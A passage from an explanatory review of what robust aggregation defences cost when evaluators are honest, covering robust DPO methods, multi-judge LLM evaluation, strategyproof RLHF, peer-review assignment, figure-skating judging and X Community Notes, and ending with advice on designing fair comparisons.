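*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called DPO-PRO, which starts from an estimate of the share q who prefer one answer in each pair, for example from repeated votes. It shifts q by √(ρq(1 − q)) against the answer the model currently favours, where the constant ρ acts as a tolerance level. At ρ = 0.1, a 70 percent preference shifts by about 14 points, so the model learns about 56 percent. A 60 percent preference would shift past the halfway mark, so the model settles on a tie. The same happens to every preference weaker than about 65 percent at ρ = 0.1, or about 54 percent at ρ = 0.008. If each pair has only one vote,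 q is 0 or 1 and the shift is zero, so DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO and neither weakens the learned preferences nor protects against biased feedback.

Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO with plain DPO and Dr.DPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr.DPO, which is designed to give unreliable pairs less weight. All figures in the table are percentages, and the three values for DPO-PRO are for ρ = 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1.

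| Test and measure | Model | Plain DPO | Defended methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, improvement in win rate over the starting model | gpt2-large | 22.2 | label smoothing 18.3; robust DPO 24.3 |
| Dialogue, same measure | Llama-2-7b | 45.8 | label smoothing 39.2; robust DPO 51.2 |
| General instructions, win rate by reward model | Phi-3-mini | 29.8 | Dr.DPO 29.4; DPO-PRO 32.6, 31.3, 27.2 |
| General instructions, win rate by GPT-4o-mini | Phi-3-mini | 43.8 | Dr.DPO 44.9; DPO-PRO 43.2, 41.7, 40.3 |
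| Public-health task, win rate by GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | Dr.DPO 40.0; DPO-PRO 35.3 (ρ = 0.1 only) |

None of these results has an error bar. In both dialogue tests, label smoothing did worse than plain DPO and robust DPO did better, as the calculation for reward alone would predict. Real errors in the dataset could also explain robust DPO's advantage.

The labels for general instructions were clean because a reward model defined the true preferences and the researchers flipped none of them. At the mildest setting of ρ, DPO-PRO beat plain DPO by 2.8 points when scored by the reward model and lost by 0.5 when scored by GPT-4o-mini. At the strongest setting, it lost by 2.6 and 3.4 points respectively. Both win rates fell with each increase in ρ, similar to how a trimmed mean loses precision with each additional pair of scores it drops.

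The largest losses, 15 points for Dr.DPO and nearly 20 for DPO-PRO, were on the public-health task, in which the models wrote rules for deciding which mothers in a health programme should receive phone calls from staff. But with 30 percent of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3 to 63.9 percent and Dr.DPO's from 40.0 to 54.8 percent. Wrong labels should not improve a model this much, so something other than label quality probably affected the results, perhaps chance differences between training runs.

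### The largest comparison

Cho and colleagues trained models with plain DPO and with several defences on the same labels, then had a reward model compare the answers. A score of 50 means the defended model ties with the undefended one. Label smoothing scored below 50 in 18 of 21 comparisons (three models on seven sets of prompts), with an average of 46.1.

They tested newer defences on four datasets, with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. RE-PO weights each label by its estimated probability of being right, and γ-PO gives each pair its own target margin. ROPO combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering of suspicious pairs. PLC-DPO, their own method, uses the model's current margins to classify each label as right, reversed or close to a tie, and trains in the opposite direction on labels that look reversed. The table gives average scores on each dataset with no flips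 added, and counts results over all 57 comparisons.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | Wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 21, 2, 34 |
| Dr.DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 31, 3, 23 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 24, 3, 30 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 28, 0, 29 |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49, 0, 8 |

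(The paper also has a baseline named rDPO, but cites a method that corrects for answer length as its source. Its scores may therefore say nothing about robust DPO.)

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Cho and colleagues also trained plain DPO with three random seeds and compared each run with a fixed plain DPO run that shared a seed with one of them. The average scores were 47.6 and 46.9 on two large sets of prompts, and 41.3 on a set of only 80. If the run with the matching seed tied at 50, the other two averaged about 46, 45 and 37 on the three sets. An undefended model can therefore score several points below another undefended model just because the reference run happened to turn out well.

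Label smoothing's average of 46 is no worse than that, so its 18 losses are weak evidence that it lowers performance. The comparisons are also not independent, because all 57 use only ten undefended runs as opponents, and one lucky run can lower seven scores at once. For RE-PO, Dr.DPO and γ-PO, the data are consistent with no effect, but also with a drop or gain of a few points.

ROPO's losses on Nectar and HH-Golden are too large for this explanation. In a separate test with one model on Nectar, ROPO averaged 25.9 on the original labels and 69.3 when the researchers flipped 30 percent of them. In Anscombe's terms, ROPO's premium is 24 points and its payout is 19, so it is worth using only if such heavy noise is more likely than not. PLC-DPO scored 50.0 and 72.3 in the same test, so it had no measurable premium. It also took no longer to train than plain DPO.

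### How clean the labels were

Cho and colleagues use "clean" to mean that they added no label flips. A reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. Some of these labels may be wrong, and others may reflect honest differences of judgement. A defence that beats plain DPO on this dataset may be correcting real errors, in which case its score does not measure how much the defence reduces performance when every evaluator is honest.

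The reward model appears to have also judged the answers, so a method that overrides labels could also gain by moving towards that model's preferences. This does not explain the whole gain, because PLC-DPO also beat plain DPO when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a smaller sample, with win rates of 57 percent on 200 prompts and 61 percent on 80.

Two results suggest that PLC-DPO's advantage does not come only from finding wrong labels. Its highest average was on HH-Golden, a dataset whose makers replaced the preferred answers with better ones, so the labels should be unusually reliable. And when Cho and colleagues flipped 5 percent of the labels, all on hard pairs, the average weight PLC-DPO gave to a label being reversed was 0.07 for flipped labels and 0.28 for untouched ones. It did much better when 20 percent were flipped at random, giving 0.47 to flipped labels and 0.20 to the others. The method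 compares each margin with a running average, so it will treat some honest labels as suspect in any dataset.

If the gain has other causes, an undefended method might achieve it too. RSO is a variant of preference training that uses rejection sampling and accepts every label as given. In the 21 comparisons that included label smoothing, RSO averaged 55.7 against plain DPO, and PLC-DPO averaged 59.0. PLC-DPO's advantage is therefore 9 points over plain DPO but only about 3 over RSO, the better undefended method.

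Developers may not need a defence even when some labels are wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves that standard training can stay nearly error-free despite randomly flipped labels if the data form tight, well-separated groups. It suggests checking a dataset for this structure before choosing a robust method.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces two methods, WDPO and KLDPO, that train for the worst case within a set of distributions around the training data. *TPO* (2026) distinguishes them from methods aimed at wrong labels because they also protect against users whose prompts or preferences differ from those in the training data. Users can differ in this way even when every evaluator is honest, so a test of how much performance is lost when the protection isn't needed requires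 users who match the training data as well as honest labels. Kim and colleagues argue that this loss is likely to be high, because the worst case can put weight on prompts and answers that almost never occur.

### Combining several judges

Developers also use language models as evaluators, often several at once. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, had ten such judges each score 2,000 answers for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. They tried to predict an overall rating by combining the ten scores. The ratings came from a language model playing one of 14 characters, such as a child or a chief executive, so the study used no human preferences.

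With no contamination, the plain mean of the ten scores explained 49.8 percent of the variation in the ratings. A small neural network that learned to combine the scores explained 57.8 percent, and a simpler model with one curve per judge explained 57.5 percent. Both learned combinations therefore improved on the mean by about 8 percentage points.

More than half of that gain came from adjusting the scale, since a straight-line fit reached 54.4 percent. The remaining 3 points are a small difference on a test set of about 400 answers. The mean is also a weak baseline here, because the ten judges measure different qualities and some deserve more weight than others, even if all are honest.

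When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them harsher or more generous, the mean of the scores lost up to 40 percent of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations of scores changed much less. Part of the mean's loss would not matter in preference training, because a judge who adds one point to every answer makes the predicted ratings less accurate but does not change which answer ranks higher.

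The learned combinations were more vulnerable to bias in the ratings they trained on. They still explained more than half of the variation when 30 percent of the raters made random errors, but less than 40 percent when half of the raters scored systematically too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores. The plain mean would have done better because it does not train on these ratings. Learning the weights protects against biased judges only if the people or models who supply the training ratings are mostly reliable.

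### Labellers with a stake in the result

Labellers may misreport because they want to influence the finished model. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) study a system that fine-tunes a language model in rounds. Each labeller reports the probability that one answer is better than another, and the system later learns which answer customers preferred. If the system uses the median report, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

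The proof of this result relies on labellers reporting dishonestly, so the result does not measure how much is lost by using the median when they are honest. The model assumes that labellers want influence, and under a median rule only the middle report has any. They therefore converge on a common report that may be unrelated to their real opinions.

In Hao and Duan's analysis, plain averaging also has regret proportional to T, partly because they measure regret against the single most accurate labeller. With ten equally accurate, honest labellers, the mean and the median both easily beat that benchmark. If one labeller is far more accurate than the rest, both do worse than the benchmark in every round. Hao and Duan propose weighting labellers by their accuracy, much like the rule for mobile crowdsourcing workers, and this reduces regret to order √T.

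In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how much is lost by removing the incentive to lie altogether. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting. The aim is to maximise the average satisfaction of labellers whose tastes may differ. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method has a worst-case expected loss of at least (k − 1)/k, and in the worst case achieves at most 1/k of the best possible satisfaction. For ten labellers, these bounds are 0.9 and 10 percent, and more data does not improve them.

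The proof treats training as an election. By a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options (or pick at random among such rules). Suppose the rule always follows labeller 1, who values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99. The other nine labellers value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, with an average value of 0.1, although B would have given almost 1. All ten labellers told the truth, and the loss arises because the rule must ignore nine of them to ensure that nobody gains by lying.

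This is a worst case that depends on strong disagreement among the labellers. If all ten had the same tastes, following one of them would only waste the data from the other nine.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that comes close to being strategyproof when the model can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently. It estimates how much each labeller values each of d features and takes the median across labellers, feature by feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in these estimates. If each labeller truthfully judges n pairs, the loss is at most of order

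√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the pairs cover the relevant behaviour. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean when tastes differ, and shrinks as more labellers join. The second comes from estimation error. If all the labellers share the same tastes, only the second term remains. Pooling their votes would then give a bound of order √(d/(kn)), which is smaller by a factor of k√k, or about 32 for ten labellers.

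The actual loss is probably much smaller than this factor suggests. The factor is a ratio of upper bounds, and the method's bound gets worse with each added labeller, even one who is honest and agrees with the rest. With independent, normally distributed errors, the variance of the median of ten estimates is only 38 percent higher than the variance of their mean.

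## Human panels and rating systems in use

Conference organisers, sports federations and social media platforms use defences against biased evaluators in real decisions. Unlike simulations, their records show how people judge when something is at stake. But nobody knows for certain which evaluators were honest, and the same event rarely takes place both with and without the defence. Researchers therefore have to look at what the defence discards, such as a well-matched reviewer or a judge's score, and infer how much harm the defence would do if every evaluator were honest.

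### Keeping competing reviewers apart

At many academic conferences, reviewers have also submitted papers. The organisers accept only some papers, so a reviewer who marks down a rival's work improves their own chances. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, study the usual remedy. The organisers split the authors into two halves, each half reviews only the other half's papers, and the organisers choose the accepted papers separately within each half. No reviewer can then affect whether their own paper is accepted. But if the best reviewer for a paper is in the same half as its author, the organisers have to use someone less suitable, even if nobody would have cheated.

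Conferences usually give each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, which estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper. They then choose the assignment with the highest total score. Dhull and colleagues define the price of strategyproofness as the share of that total lost because of the split.

If each author has written one paper, a random split keeps at least half of the total on average, because each match has a slightly better than even chance of having its reviewer and author in different halves. A careful split can do better, but no method can guarantee more than (k + 1)/(2k + 1) of the total, where k is the number of reviews per paper, which is two-thirds for one review and four-sevenths for three. For one review, suppose Ann is the only expert on Ben's paper, Ben is the only expert on Carla's, and Carla is the only expert on Ann's. Any split into two groups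 puts at least two of them together, so at least one paper loses its expert.

One of the paper's algorithms, cycle-breaking, first finds the best assignment with one reviewer per paper, which always consists of loops like the one above. It then places the people in each loop alternately in the two halves. This keeps every match in a loop with an even number of people and loses only the weakest match in a loop with an odd number.

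Dhull and colleagues tested their methods on data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. When they paired 883 papers with one author each, splitting them randomly into two halves lost less than 20 percent of the match quality. With one review per paper, cycle-breaking lost less than 1 percent. Real authorship makes the task harder, because papers have several authors and the organisers must keep each network of co-authors in the same half.

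Reviewers can also cheat by influencing which papers they are assigned. Conferences often let reviewers bid for papers, and a reviewer may bid for a friend's paper to praise it or a rival's to get it rejected. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, simulated such bids on the ICLR data. Under the standard assignment method, a reviewer who was only the eighth-best match for a paper could guarantee being assigned it.

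One defence caps the probability that any reviewer is assigned any particular paper. It calculates the probabilities that give the highest expected match quality under this cap, then uses them to draw a random assignment. With a 50 percent cap, an honest reviewer who is by far the best match for a paper gets it at most half the time.

| Defence, ICLR 2018 data, three reviews per paper | Match quality kept |
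|---|---|
| Random halves, Dhull and colleagues | 83.2% |
| Halves chosen by an adapted cycle-breaking algorithm, Dhull and colleagues | 88.3% |
| The same, without the 53 reviewers who wrote more than three papers | 91.1% |
| Random assignment with a 50 percent cap, Jecmen and colleagues | 90.8% |

Either defence can keep about nine-tenths of the match quality, well above the worst case for a split. A paper that loses its best reviewer can usually get another who is nearly as suitable. Removing the most prolific authors from the reviewer pool gives the organisers more freedom in choosing the halves, because those authors link many papers.

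The similarity scores come from comparing papers with reviewers' earlier writing. Neither study measured whether the reviews got worse, so a 10 percent loss in match quality does not mean that 10 percent more decisions are wrong. Individual papers can also lose much more than the average. Dhull and colleagues prove that a split can leave a paper with no competent reviewer, as happens to Ann, Ben or Carla.

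Using more groups can avoid the loss of expertise. If each author has one paper and each paper gets three reviews, seven groups are enough to keep every match in the best assignment. But the organisers must then choose the accepted papers separately in each group, and some groups will be stronger than others. Suppose a third of 883 papers deserve acceptance and the organisers accept the best third of each group. If they split the papers at random, they would reject about 6 deserving papers with two equal groups and about 14 with seven, even with perfect scoring. In the ICLR data, the groups the algorithms chose had similar review scores, so this loss of deserving papers was probably small.

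Random assignment also has a benefit when every reviewer is honest. If a conference that uses the standard method publishes its similarity scores and its algorithm, anyone can work out who reviewed which paper. With a 50 percent cap, nobody can use this information to identify a reviewer with more than 50 percent confidence.

### Drawing judges by lot

Figure skating officials introduced a different kind of random selection in 2004, after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* describes how it worked. Twelve anonymous judges scored each programme, and a computer picked nine of them at random. It then dropped the highest and lowest of the nine scores in each category and averaged the other seven.

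John Emerson, a statistician at Yale University, examined the women's short programme at the 2006 European Championships, where a computer randomly chose which judges' scores counted. Because all twelve judges had scored every skater, Emerson could isolate the effect of this draw. Only 50 of the 220 possible panels would have produced the same ranking. The leader was safe with 66.43 points, but the next four skaters all had between 60.04 and 60.88. Some of the judges may have been biased, but a draw can change a close ranking whenever judges disagree, even if they are all honest.

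If the judges are honest and equally accurate, averaging nine scores drawn from the twelve gives a variance a third higher than averaging all twelve. Dropping the highest and lowest of the nine adds another 6 percent if the judges' errors are normally distributed. Most of the lost precision therefore comes from the draw.

The draw also does not reduce a biased judge's average influence. Ignoring trimming, a judge who adds b points to a skater's score raises the average of twelve by b/12. With the draw, that judge's score has a three-quarters chance of counting, and if it counts, it raises the average of nine by b/9, so the expected effect is still b/12. The draw can help only if it discourages judges from making deals, since a judge who agrees to favour a skater cannot be sure that the score will count. Emerson recommended using all twelve scores.

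Figure skating ended anonymous judging in 2016, but still chooses its judging panels by lot at major championships. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, study ten seasons of scores by 620 judges. They also simulate the 2026 Winter Olympics, where organisers typically drew nine judges from a pool of thirteen for each of an event's two parts. One simulation assumes that every judge is honest. It treats the official scores as the skaters' true quality and adds random noise to each judge's score, with a standard deviation of 3.00 points in the first part of the ice dance and 3.62 in the second.

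Honest disagreement alone changed the champion in 32–34 percent of the simulated ice dance events and 14–19 percent of the women's events. When Liu and Shen added the national biases they had estimated, the figures rose to 45–57 percent in ice dance and 20–27 percent in the women's events. No redraw changed the champion in the men's or pairs' event, where the winners had finished more than ten points ahead.

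The figures for honest judges show how often nine of them can pick a different winner in a close contest. They do not measure the loss from drawing judges at random, because all the simulated judges were equally accurate and it made no difference which nine the organisers drew. The draw reduces precision only because it leaves out the other four judges. Seating all thirteen would lower the variance of the average by about 31 percent, which would make changes of champion less common but would not prevent them.

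### What trimming costs and prevents

Figure skating still drops the highest and lowest scores, but this gives little protection against the biases that Liu and Shen found. They calculate that trimming removes only about 3 percent of the effect of a typical judge's favouritism towards a compatriot on the mean score, and 12.5 percent for a judge at the 95th percentile of bias. A typical bias is small compared with honest disagreement, so the biased score is often not the highest. When it is the highest, the rule drops it but keeps another high score that it would otherwise have dropped. On an honest panel, trimming raises the variance of the mean score by 6 percent.

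Trimming might also change how judges behave. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) examines freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and all five scores counted. The sport then switched to six judges (occasionally seven) and dropped the highest and lowest scores. The study covers 29,383 scores from before and after the change.

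Before the change, judges gave compatriots more points than the rest of the panel did, by an average of 0.43 in men's events and 0.58 in women's. Afterwards the gaps were −0.10 and 0.21, and the remaining favouritism was not statistically significant in most tests. One possible reason is that the official results show which scores the rule dropped, so a judge who favours a compatriot may stand out from the panel. Trimming may not explain the whole drop, because the sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges soon afterwards. In figure skating, which also trims scores, judges still favour compatriots.

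The freeski panel also grew from five judges to six when trimming began, which can hide the precision lost to trimming. If one honest judge's score has a variance of 1, the old average of five had a variance of 0.200. Under normal noise, the trimmed mean of six has a variance of 0.184, while a plain average of the same six would have a variance of 0.167. Trimming therefore raises the variance by about 10 percent. Adding the sixth judge more than offset this increase, so a simple comparison of the two periods would wrongly suggest that trimming improves precision when every judge is honest.

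Fear of standing out could also lead honest judges to give the scores they expect their colleagues to give. Their scores would then agree more but contain less independent information. Krumer and colleagues found no sign of this. After the change, the spread of scores for each run stayed about the same, and in men's events it rose slightly.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, lets users write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This approach, called bridging, is meant to stop one political camp from voting its own notes through.

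Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the main model behind the rule. It codes a rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The model estimates these positions from the ratings alone. If the rater and the note are on the same side, fᵤfₙ is positive and raises the predicted rating, so a favourable rating adds little to iₙ, the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. To appear in public, a note must generally have an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several other tests.

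X publishes about 9 percent of notes. Not all the rest are losses, since many are wrong or answer posts that need no correction. Notes that link to professional fact-checks are probably more accurate than most, but a study by the fact-checking organisation Maldita found that only 15.2 percent of them became visible, against 8.3 percent of all notes (Poynter, 2025). Maldita has an interest in the success of such notes. The result suggests that many accurate notes stay hidden, but it does not show how many of them X would have published under another rule.

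*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the bridging rule with the one it replaced in February 2022. The old rule accepted a note if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful, whoever they were. Bridging reached a verdict, helpful or not helpful, on a smaller share of notes than the old rule did.

Bertani and colleagues also asked ten independent evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the change and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The loss of coverage is therefore clearer than any gain in quality. The 160 notes were a random sample of all notes, not just published ones, so this test provides little evidence of how well either rule selects notes.

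### Too few ratings or too little agreement

A note can stay hidden because raters disagree about it or because too few people have rated it. Laprevotte shows that the model pulls iₙ towards zero, roughly as if every note started with nine ratings that gave it no credit. If a note's k real ratings are on average r̄ above what the model expects from viewpoint and generosity, then

iₙ ≈ r̄ × k / (k + 9)

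A note with an r̄ of 0.5 needs 36 ratings for its iₙ to reach 0.40, and one with an r̄ of 0.45 needs 72. A favourable rating can even lower a note's iₙ. If the note with 36 ratings receives another that is only 0.3 above expectation, its iₙ falls to just below 0.40, provided nothing else in the model changes.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every test in the main model except the one for iₙ. About a third would have passed that test too with enough further ratings like those they already had. But 44 percent of the older notes in this third received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

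This part of the loss comes from both the defence against manipulation and a shortage of raters. The model requires more evidence partly to stop a few accounts from pushing a note through, but with more raters, X could publish these notes without weakening that defence. The shortage also explains most differences between languages. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X published 7.8 percent of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes that had at least five ratings. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 percent.

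Disagreement matters even when a note has plenty of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a version of the model with two scales of viewpoint, the first of which they interpret as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second scale and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

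A shortage of ratings cannot easily explain this gap. Some of the hidden notes may be less helpful, and they had a low iₙ under both versions of the model. But if such a note is accurate and people reject it because they distrust its sources, the rule suppresses it even though every rater is honest, and more ratings would not help.

The low publication rate may also drive honest contributors away. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and suggests that contributors may stop writing if most of their notes aren't rated helpful. Earlier research that Laprevotte cites found that people whose first note was published were far more likely to write again.

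### How much delay the rule adds

Notes that do appear often arrive late. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that a post received its first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours. Bertani and colleagues cite a half-life of about six hours for reposts on X, so a typical note arrives after most of the sharing.

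The bridging rule causes only part of this delay. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes reached helpful status a median of 6.2 hours after someone wrote them. Much of the 15.3 hours therefore passes before the note exists. Any rating system would also have to wait for ratings, so the delay due to bridging is probably well under six hours.

Laprevotte estimated how much a different rule could reduce the delay and lost coverage. The proposed rule publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X published earlier. The comparison covers support and opposition on each side of the viewpoint scale, and the number of raters on each side and at the extremes. A note must also pass further safety tests. Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, of which X had published 91,670. The proposed rule would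 have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39 percent. For notes published under both rules, the proposed rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note. These users rated the extra notes helpful 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for all the notes X had published. The current rule therefore seems to hide tens of thousands of notes that most people would find helpful.

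Publishing the missing notes would weaken one kind of protection. If X added the proposed rule to its current one, five established accounts working together could get 17.7 percent of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0 percent. However, a single account could block only 5.6 percent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 percent. Some notes are therefore missing because the current rule makes it hard to push bad notes through, but that rule also makes it easy to block good ones.

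## What overhead to expect, and how to test for it

A designer can estimate a defence's overhead before deploying it by running a simulation and setting how honest the panel is. For simple defences, the designer can calculate the overhead with arithmetic. The overhead depends mainly on why the honest evaluators' scores differ.

Under equal noise, all evaluators judge the same quantity with the same skill and differ only by chance. Under unequal accuracy, some are noisier than others. Under real disagreement, evaluators have lasting differences of view, and the learner should serve the panel's average. A rare minority signal is something true that only a few evaluators can see, such as a security flaw that two specialists on a panel of ten notice. Unless noted otherwise, the table assumes ten evaluators and compares each defence with the plain mean. For unequal accuracy, five evaluators have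 a noise variance of 1 and five have a variance of 9.

| Honest condition | Defence | Expected cost | Does it fade with time? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | Trimmed mean or median | Variance up 5% (one score dropped from each end) to 38% (median) | Total regret keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the run's length | Calculation and simulated variances |
| Equal noise | Multiplicative trust weights | Variance 1.1 to 7.5 times the mean's after 500 checks | No, it grows with every check | Calculation from the settings of Ghasemi and Crowley |
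| Equal noise | Control questions | Variance up 22% at 100 answers per worker, 2% at 10,000 | Yes, as workers answer more | Formula of Liu and colleagues |
| Unequal accuracy | Median | Variance about 30% below the mean's, but twice that of the best weights | No | Calculation |
| Unequal accuracy | Accuracy weights | Variance up to 64% below the mean's | The gain lasts | Calculation |
| Unequal accuracy | Multiplicative trust weights | A gain at first, a loss after about 45 checks | No, the gain turns into a loss | Calculation |
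| Real disagreement | Trimmed mean or median | Near zero if views are balanced; otherwise an error of up to √(f̂/(n − f̂)) standard deviations for the trimmed mean | No | Proof by Yang and colleagues; training runs by Chen and colleagues |
| Real disagreement | Multiplicative trust weights | One person's views gradually replace the panel's | No, it grows | Calculation |
| Rare minority signal | Trimmed mean or median | The whole signal, if f̂ or fewer evaluators have it | No | Arithmetic |
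| Rare minority signal | Influence that grows with a good record | About the first ten items, when guarding against 1,000 fake identities | Yes | Proof by Resnick and Sami |

Under unequal accuracy, the median's overhead depends heavily on the baseline. The noise distribution on that panel has an average height of 0.266 at its centre, so the formula for large panels gives the median a variance of about 0.35. That is lower than the mean's 0.5 but about twice the 0.18 achieved by the best weights, which are the best undefended method.

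The rows on equal noise and unequal accuracy give variances. In a well-tuned learner, regret rises by about the same percentage as the variance in a long run, and by less in a short one. The entries for multiplicative trust weights are the least certain, because Ghasemi and Crowley reported regret on their honest panel but not what happened to the weights.

### Why one test finds almost nothing and another finds 22 points

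Ghasemi and Crowley call the regret their defence adds on an honest panel negligible, while training runs by Chen and colleagues with only honest workers lost up to 22 percentage points of accuracy. The two results are compatible. Ghasemi and Crowley's simulated evaluators had no bias, so their defence had no lasting disagreement to suppress. In the training runs that lost the most accuracy, each worker's images came mostly from a few classes, and the rule discarded 14 of the 16 values for each number in the model.

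Chen and colleagues' own results also include small losses. With similar data and a tolerance level of one, the loss was 0.79 points, which could be partly due to chance.

The same contrast can arise in a bandit problem with a single defence. In the earlier example with ten actions and 5,000 rounds, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 adds about 4 units of regret under equal noise. Now suppose there are only two actions, and eight evaluators score action A at −0.5, two score it at 4.5, and all ten score action B at 0. A's mean is 0.5, so it is the better action for the panel as a whole. The trimmed mean drops both high scores and is −0.5, so the learner settles on B and incurs up to 2,500 units of regret. If each score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, A's trimmed mean rises to about −0.12 on average, which is still below B's.

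Worst-case theory predicts the direction of such losses better than their size. For honest workers, the lower limit on the error factor is f̂/(n − f̂), and the best guarantee Chen and colleagues prove is 84 times as large. Between f̂ = 2 and f̂ = 7, the lower limit grows more than fivefold, but the measured loss with very different data grew only from 12.6 to 22.2 points. A designer therefore has to measure the loss instead of calculating it from the formula.

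### Setting up the comparison

The test starts with the choice of undefended learner, because comparison with a weak one makes any defence's overhead look small. In *Through the looking glass*, Schumi and Wittes (2011) discuss trials that ask whether a new drug is unacceptably worse than an existing one. They insist on a "fair fight", and their example of an unfair one is a trial that gives the existing drug at too low a dose. UCB1 with its usual constant is a similarly unfair comparison here, since its regret was about 300 in the ten-action example and a tuned learner's was 31. If honest evaluators differ in accuracy, the undefended learner should weight them accordingly. If the defence uses checks, the undefended learner should have the same number and be free to learn from them directly.

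The experimenter should choose this baseline on seeds separate from the test seeds. Picking the best of several learners on the test seeds would favour a lucky one and exaggerate the defence's overhead.

Later versions of a defence need to be compared with the same baseline as the first. Schumi and Wittes describe "biocreep", in which each new drug is only slightly worse than the one before, but the last is much worse than the original. If three successive versions of a defence each add 9 units of regret to the previous one, each stays within a limit of 10 when compared with its predecessor, but together they add 27.

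Next, the designer fixes the tolerance level, learning rate and checking rate at the values the defence would use under attack. Retuning them for an honest panel could remove the overhead the test is meant to measure, since a trimmed mean with f̂ = 0 is just the plain mean. The same settings must also pass a separate test with biased evaluators, because otherwise a defence that does nothing could come out best.

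Both learners then run on the same random seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, analyses this design. With n seeds, the variance of the estimated difference is

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) × Cov

where Cov is the covariance between the two learners' results on the same seed. If a seed that is hard for one learner is also hard for the other, the shared difficulty cancels when the experimenter subtracts one result from the other. When both learners' results have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.8, pairing is worth five times as many independent runs.

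Sharma tested this on a simulated economy with 100 households, comparing tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one of the policy goals, the basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a 95 percent confidence interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which does not even settle the direction. (If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate worse.)

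In a bandit problem, giving the defended and undefended learners the same seed may not give them the same noise. Their random draws can stop matching once they choose different actions, or once the defended learner draws a random number to decide whether to check. To prevent this, the experimenter can generate in advance the scores each evaluator would give on the first, second and later plays of every action, and use a separate stream of random numbers for the checks.

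The experimenter should repeat the comparison under several conditions in which every evaluator is honest, including noise of different shapes as well as sizes. *Robust Estimation*, a survey of the field, describes how Tukey simulated mild outliers in 1960 by drawing up to a tenth of the readings from a normal distribution three times as wide. When a tenth of the readings come from the wider distribution, the median is as precise as the mean, so a test with purely normal noise may overstate how much precision a robust average loses.

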